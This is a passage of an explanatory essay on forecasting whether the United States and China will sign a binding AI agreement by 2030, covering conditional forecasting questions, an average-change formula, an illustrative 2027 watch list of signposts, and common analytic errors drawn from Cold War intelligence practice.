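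Suppose there is a 10% chance that both governments will want binding limits by 2030, and a 50% chance that they could agree on workable ones if they did. A treaty requires both, so its probability is 10% × 50%, or 5%. Perfect verification and drafting would raise that only to 10%, while certainty that both governments wanted limits would raise it to 50%. With these numbers, signs that governments want an agreement deserve more attention than signs that one is feasible.

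The two conditions are related, because a government that wants an agreement can pay for research and admit inspectors. Feasibility also depends on the goal. Before the war of October 1973, Israel judged that Egypt was too weak to defeat it. Grabo considers this judgment largely correct, but President Sadat had calculated that even an unsuccessful attack would achieve his political goal. A forecaster who asks only whether governments could verify a strict treaty could similarly fail to predict a narrow one, as many observers of the nuclear test talks did before 1963.

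### Asking conditional questions

The forecasting website Metaculus has a question format that suits signposts, called a conditional pair. It asks for the chance of an outcome if some earlier event happens, and the chance if it does not. For example, a pair could ask how likely the United States and China are to be parties to a binding agreement by the end of 2030 if they publish a definition of a reportable AI incident by the end of 2027, and how likely if they do not. The gap between the two answers shows how much the forecaster expects to learn from the event.

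The Forecasting Research Institute tested a way to find useful signposts. It asked 21 experts and three highly skilled general forecasters which events would most change their estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, then turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight skilled forecasters estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their own estimates. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from forecasting platforms. The sample was small, but the result suggests that the most widely discussed events are often not the most useful to watch.

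The institute's measure takes into account how likely an event is as well as how much it would change the forecast. A simple version is the average size of the change, whichever way the event turns out. With p as the starting estimate, a as the event's chance if an agreement is coming and b as its chance if none is:

**average change = 2 × p × (1 − p) × |a − b|**

From a starting forecast of 5%, the average change is 9.5 percentage points times the difference between a and b. For an exchange of data-centre inspectors, where a is 20% and b is 2%, the average change would be 1.7 points. For a joint text with the same wording on both sides, where a is 60% and b is 15%, it would be 4.3 points. The inspectors' visits would be stronger evidence if they happened, but the joint text is the better choice for a forecaster with time to follow only one question.

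Conditional questions can also reveal disagreement among forecasters about whether an event makes an outcome more or less likely. The institute's experts thought extinction would be more than twice as likely if AI systems first caused a certain kind of serious harm, such as preventing many citizens from voting. A reader objected that such a shock might lower the risk by making governments act. The institute replied that only four to six experts had answered each question, and that a similar group in another study expected deadlier incidents to lower the risk. A serious AI accident could also push Washington and Beijing towards limits on AI or lead them to blame each other, so it is a poor signpost until their response is known.

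Some signposts also affect the outcome. In 1962, President Kennedy was more likely to warn publicly against Soviet missiles in Cuba if missiles were on their way, but he gave the warnings to keep them out. For such cases, Zlotnick suggests imagining even odds before the event and asking what the odds would be afterwards. If a large verification programme would move even odds to 3 to 2 in favour of a treaty, its ratio is 1.5.

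### A watch list for 2027

*Indicators or Signposts of Change*, a guide to the method, recommends a separate list of expected events for each hypothesis, so the watch list includes events that fit a future without a treaty. The first, third, fourth and fifth dates come from the official calendar, and the others are deadlines chosen for this list. Each estimate is illustrative, starts from 5% and considers only one event.

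| Date in 2027 | Yes-or-no test | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 February | Has the United States licensed chips for a data centre serving a Chinese developer, on AI safety conditions that China publicly accepts? | Up to 44% | Stays near 5% |
| 31 March | Have both governments confirmed that their AI dialogue has held a session? | Up to 6% | Down to 1% |
| End of the UN dialogue in May | Have the United States and China jointly asked scientists to propose a threshold? | Up to 26% | Stays near 5% |
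| 22 June | Does the Geneva summit's final text name catastrophic or severe risks? | Up to 7% | Down to 4% |
| 23 November | Have UN members adopted a framework for managing AI risks? | Up to 7% | Down to 4% |
| 31 December | Have the two governments published a joint text on AI in the same words? | Up to 17% | Down to 2% |
| 31 December | Have they published a definition of a reportable incident? | Up to 21% | Down to 3% |
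| 31 December | Does a federal law require outside testing of frontier models? | Up to 11% | Down to 3% |
| 31 December | Have inspectors from each country taken part in a trial at a data centre in the other? | Up to 34% | Down to 4% |
| 31 December | Has either government suspended the AI dialogue? | Down to 2% | Up to 6% |
| 31 December | Has Congress overridden state frontier laws without binding federal standards? | Down to 3% | Stays near 5% |
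| 31 December | Have the two governments signed a broad trade deal with only a general phrase about AI? | Down to 3% | Up to 7% |

Forecasters should not multiply these results, because several of the events share a cause.

The signposts exclude two prominent events. Passage of the chip bills in Congress would not clearly raise or lower the forecast, and the AI companies could meet the White House accord's deadlines just as easily in a future without a treaty.

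### Common errors

The easiest mistake is to move the threshold after the event. If the Geneva text mentions "serious challenges" instead of severe risks, an optimist will want to count it and a sceptic will not. Writing down beforehand the exact words that would count, and who decides in doubtful cases, prevents most of these arguments. Thresholds can also shift after a surprise. Grabo recalls that many analysts who had failed to predict the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968 then worried about an invasion of Romania, although there was almost no sign of troops gathering on the Romanian border. After a surprise AI agreement on a small matter, forecasters might similarly start to expect treaties on weak evidence.

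Counting one event twice is harder to notice. A summit produces two readouts, several interviews and hundreds of articles, and Grabo warns that press reports often repeat what officials already know rather than confirm it independently. She recommends a chronology ordered by when events happened, not when they were reported. There, Bessent's November interview would appear under the Shenzhen summit, not as a new development.

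A third error is to count signs of progress but overlook their absence. Journalists are more likely to report a meeting than the lack of one. Schweitzer's *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence* describes a remedy that CIA analysts used in the 1970s when they estimated the risk of war in the Middle East. When necessary, they also asked how likely it was under each hypothesis that *only* the listed events would occur. For AI, a forecaster could ask every three months how likely so little progress would be if a treaty were coming by 2030.

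Grabo separates true negatives, where someone has checked and found nothing, from gaps in information. For example, a confirmed decision not to set up working groups is a true negative, while a lack of news about a confidential incident channel is mostly a gap.

When their names appeared beside the results, some of Schweitzer's analysts adjusted their ratings to get the result they wanted, so the office removed the names and gave the analysts a separate chart for their hunches. Schweitzer also warns against giving any event a probability of zero under a hypothesis, because if the event happened, no later evidence could make the hypothesis plausible again. For example, a forecaster who was certain that China would never admit inspectors if a treaty were coming would have to rule out a treaty if China admitted them.

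Evidence also goes out of date. In the summer of 1962, Soviet leaders gave assurances that their military aid to Cuba was purely defensive, and Zlotnick notes that no analyst would treat such assurances as permanent. The ratio for the September 2026 announcement should move towards 1 if the dialogue stops meeting, and forecasters should review it when either country changes leaders.

These methods have a limited record. Fisk's *The Sino-Soviet Border Dispute* describes a CIA experiment from September 1969, when six analysts estimated each week how likely the Soviet Union was to attack China that month. Their first estimates ranged from 20% to 85%. They then listed relevant events, merged any that overlapped and judged how likely each event was with and without an attack. For five of the six, the estimates calculated from these judgments were always lower than their intuitive ones. No attack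 came, but any method that produced low estimates would have seemed accurate that month, and Fisk did not claim that this one was generally more accurate.

He valued it more as a way to record analysts' judgments. When the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, visited Beijing that September, one analyst judged the trip irrelevant and another saw it as a strong sign that there would be no war. Because both had written down their probabilities, their colleagues could see exactly where they disagreed.
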